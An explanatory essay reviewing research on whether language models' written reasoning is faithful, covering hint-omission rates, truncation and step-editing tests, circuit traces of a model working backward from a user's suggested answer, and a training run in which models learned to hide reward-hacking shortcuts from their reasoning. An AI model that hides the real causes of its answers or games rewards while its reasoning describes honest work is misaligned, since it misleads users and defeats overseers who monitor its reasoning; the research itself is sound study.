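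The artificial model from the worked example shows how far the two effects can differ from the total effect. Suppose that whenever m = 1, the model writes an argument for B before answering, and the argument never mentions the expert. Let n = 1 if the text contains this argument. With t = 1 and s = 0, adding the expert changes the answer from A to B in all four versions below, so the total effect is always 1. The last column shows what happens if we keep the expert in the prompt but use the text written without the expert.

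| The model answers B when | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Swapping the text changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| m = 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| m = 1 or n = 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| m = 1 and n = 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

In the third version, the text is enough to produce B without the expert, but swapping the text has no effect because m is also enough. In the fourth, neither path is enough on its own, so both effects are 0 even though the expert decides the answer. The text doesn't mention the expert in any version, including the two where the answer depends on the expert.

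### The first tests

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by damaging that reasoning. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed it more than 60 percent of the time. They call reasoning post hoc if the conclusion was already fixed before the model wrote the reasoning, even when the reasoning appears before the answer.

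In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. One question asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, and the model had correctly taken 24 percent of 30 percent to get 7.2 percent. After the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent and chose 4.67 percent because 6 percent was not an option. The sets of questions ranked in nearly the same order as in the earlier test.

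The reasoning raised accuracy on AQuA from 28 to 43 percent, but on the easiest set accuracy was 96 percent with or without it. A model that can answer without the reasoning has less need to use it, which may also be why larger models relied on their reasoning less on most tasks. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit evidently didn't come just from having more tokens to compute over.

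These tests show whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, but not whether that reasoning leaves something out. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues (2023) studied omissions by adding features to prompts, such as a supposed expert's opinion, that pushed models toward a certain answer. These features changed the models' answers to BIG-Bench Hard questions, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Paul and colleagues (2024) later used mediation analysis, altering the written reasoning and measuring the effect on the answer. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) cites this among several studies that found answers often depend on both the prompt and the written reasoning.

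### How often models mention a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them released by early 2026, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer the hint favored. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7 percent of these cases overall, and the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. The rate was 79.4 percent when the prompt said the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9 percent when it cited a professor, and 35.5 percent when it presented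 the answer as one the model had given before.

However, these rates depend heavily on the method. Young also used a second method, which first searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other models. With this method, the overall rate was 82.6 percent, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. A keyword search counts any text that repeats the professor's opinion, even if the text then argues for the answer on other grounds. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent with Claude as the judge, almost twice the earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed since, so the difference is not good evidence that models have become more open. Some answers might also have changed whatever sentence was added, in which case the hint's content had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

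A reasoning model produces two texts, the reasoning itself and a final response to the user. Young compared them with a rough keyword count.

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint (%) | Final response mentions the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5 | 29.8 |

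An explanation can omit information either because the information never reached it or because the model left it out. For GPT-OSS-120B, we can usually rule out the first possibility, because the hint was in the reasoning that the model had just written and could still read. A user who sees only the final response would not learn about the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) is a further analysis of 10,506 cases where models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 percent of them, neither the reasoning nor the final response acknowledged the hint, so both possibilities remain open.

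### Training can remove the mention and keep the behavior

Models can also learn to leave shortcuts out of their written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward for each good output, and it may find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning. During training, according to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

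If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts barely changed. This is good evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although it comes from a single small run.

A model's reasoning may stop matching what it does even when training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty, which normally keeps a model close to its earlier behavior, took shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the problem. This may be because the penalty favored ordinary problem-solving text, which was close to what the models had written before, even after their solutions had changed. Chen, Benton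 and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

### Hints that act through the text without appearing in it

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission from the reasoning doesn't always prove that the reasoning misrepresents the decision. They gave hints to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each hint was a professor's opinion, a tag containing the supposed answer, or black squares marking an option. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80 percent of the time. They then measured the hint's direct and indirect effects when the reasoning didn't mention it.

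When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and question set. For Llama-3-8B, it was larger than the direct effect on two of the three sets. The direct effect was generally larger with the tag, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. A hint can therefore still influence the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it, as in the first version of the artificial model.

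These results don't show how much of the reasoning the model used. The analysis covers cases where the model switched to the hinted option, so the text written with the hint usually supports that option and may name it. Part of the indirect effect could come from the model copying the answer from that text. To test this, researchers could remove every statement of the answer from the text and measure the effect again.

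Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions happen because a short text can't include everything. They sampled 128 texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 0.9 at k = 16. But if each text independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 texts would be

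1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

So a high score is compatible with a model that rarely mentions the hint, and a user normally reads only one text. For the tag and black-square hints, the score barely rose with k in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take this difference between hints as evidence that mentions of hints are not random. However, if each text had a 0.1 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the score at k = 16 would still be only 1.6 percent, so different base rates could explain both results.

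Their distinction between incomplete and false reasoning is still useful. "The evidence favors B" can accurately describe one cause of the answer even if it doesn't mention the professor. It is false if the evidence made no difference and the model wrote the sentence only to support the professor's answer.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a circuit trace to show how the second kind of text can arise. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and got 4. The value 0.8 is wrong whether the angle is in radians (about 0.755) or degrees (about 0.921).

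The trace showed that the model got 0.8 by combining the user's suggested answer, 4, with the upcoming multiplication by 5 and working out which number would lead to 4. When the researchers intervened on the features for the suggested answer and for the multiplication, the number changed as it would if the model were working backward from 4. When the model instead had to find the square root of 0.64, the trace showed it using the square root of 64 to reach 0.8, so the internal computation matched the written step.

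The two texts look equally sound, and in both the last step may well depend on the written 0.8. If a researcher changed 0.8 to 0.6 and the model then answered 3, that would show that the final answer depends on the text, but not whether 0.8 came from the problem or from the user. To learn that, the researcher has to investigate what caused the model to write 0.8. In the addition of 36 and 59, the false account of carrying a 1 came after the answer, so it couldn't have affected the answer. The false cosine is more serious because it can lead the model to a wrong answer and make that answer look justified.

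These single examples show that both kinds of computation can occur, but not how often.

### Changing one step

Kang and colleagues, in a paper submitted as a master's project at Brown University, tested whether each written step depends on the previous one. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 additions with reasoning in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the reasoning was

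111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

They changed a number in one step, such as the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the model continued with 641. Across five kinds of step, the model gave the number that followed from the change in 39.3 percent of cases. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it gave the original sum about half the time. One possible explanation is that much of the written reasoning did not determine the answer.

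Further experiments on the step with 511 suggest another explanation. The model gave the predicted 641 in 21.1 percent of cases when the researchers changed only the second occurrence of 511, 9.4 percent when they changed only the first, and 100 percent when they changed both. The model evidently relied on the written number when the two copies agreed, and mostly used other information when they didn't.

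Kang and colleagues then changed the second copy but forced the model to use attention patterns recorded while it processed unedited additions. The predicted number appeared in 73.3 percent of cases. With patterns from other edited additions, it appeared in only 14.7 percent, so freezing attention alone did not produce the increase. They conclude that the edit shifted the model's attention elsewhere, and that the step matters more in ordinary use than the first experiment implied. Because forcing an attention pattern is an artificial intervention, the 73.3 percent figure does not measure how often the model relies on the step in ordinary use.

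In this case, an edit made the network stop using a path that it probably uses normally. This is a serious reason for caution about all tests that damage the reasoning, including those by Lanham and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can also make a network use a path it normally doesn't.

The researchers also let the model continue writing after an edit and labeled 60 continuations by hand. In 73.3 percent, the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3.3 percent it followed the error to a wrong sum. In 13.3 percent it reasoned from the error but still gave the right sum, and in 10 percent it invented a step that led back to the right sum. For 252 + 175, it once continued from an erroneous 500 by subtracting 325. As in the cosine example, the model seems to have derived the number from the result it had to produce. A test based only on the final answer would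 count every continuation that reaches the right sum as evidence that the model ignored its reasoning, even though a model that finds and corrects an error is using the text.

Adding three-digit numbers is easy enough for a model to do without writing anything down. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* studied a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires a long sequence of moves. Two GPT-OSS models solved about 95 percent of the problems, writing checks of their own work as they went. Correcting mistakes in these checks, or adding mistakes to correct ones, changed the accuracy of the final solutions. The solutions therefore depended on the content of the checks, at least when the checks had been edited.

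### Necessary but incomplete

An answer can depend on reasoning written before it, a criterion that an explanation given afterwards meets less easily. Researchers can often test this dependence by editing the text, without looking inside the network. But an answer's dependence on the reasoning does not make the reasoning grounded, which requires the reasoning to depend on the state it describes. The sentence "The cosine is 0.8" can cause the answer even if no calculation of a cosine produced that sentence.

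Written reasoning can also meet the *content* reading of a shared algorithm one step at a time. Kang and colleagues treat the written reasoning as a causal model, with a variable for each number and an arrow from each number to those calculated from it. Researchers can then test each arrow with interchange interventions, provided the edit doesn't change which arrows the network uses. They can also compare a written step with the computation that produced it, as in the example of the square root of 0.64. Written reasoning meets the *process* reading only if the computation that produces the answer also follows those steps.

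None of this makes the reasoning complete. In the invented numerical example, replacing the text written with the hint lowers the probability of B from 0.90 to 0.30, so the high probability of B depends on the text. But the hint also has a direct effect of 0.20, and the text may never mention the hint. Even a direct effect of zero wouldn't show that the reasoning is complete. In the first version of the artificial model, the expert influences the answer only through the text, but a reader of that text wouldn't learn that there was an expert.

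To check whether written reasoning omits a cause, a researcher has to vary a suspected cause, measure how it affects the answer both through the written reasoning and without passing through it, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. This works for hints because the researcher put them in the prompt. When nobody suspects a cause, the written reasoning may be the only clue to it, and the training run that Google analyzed shows that a model can learn to leave such a clue out.
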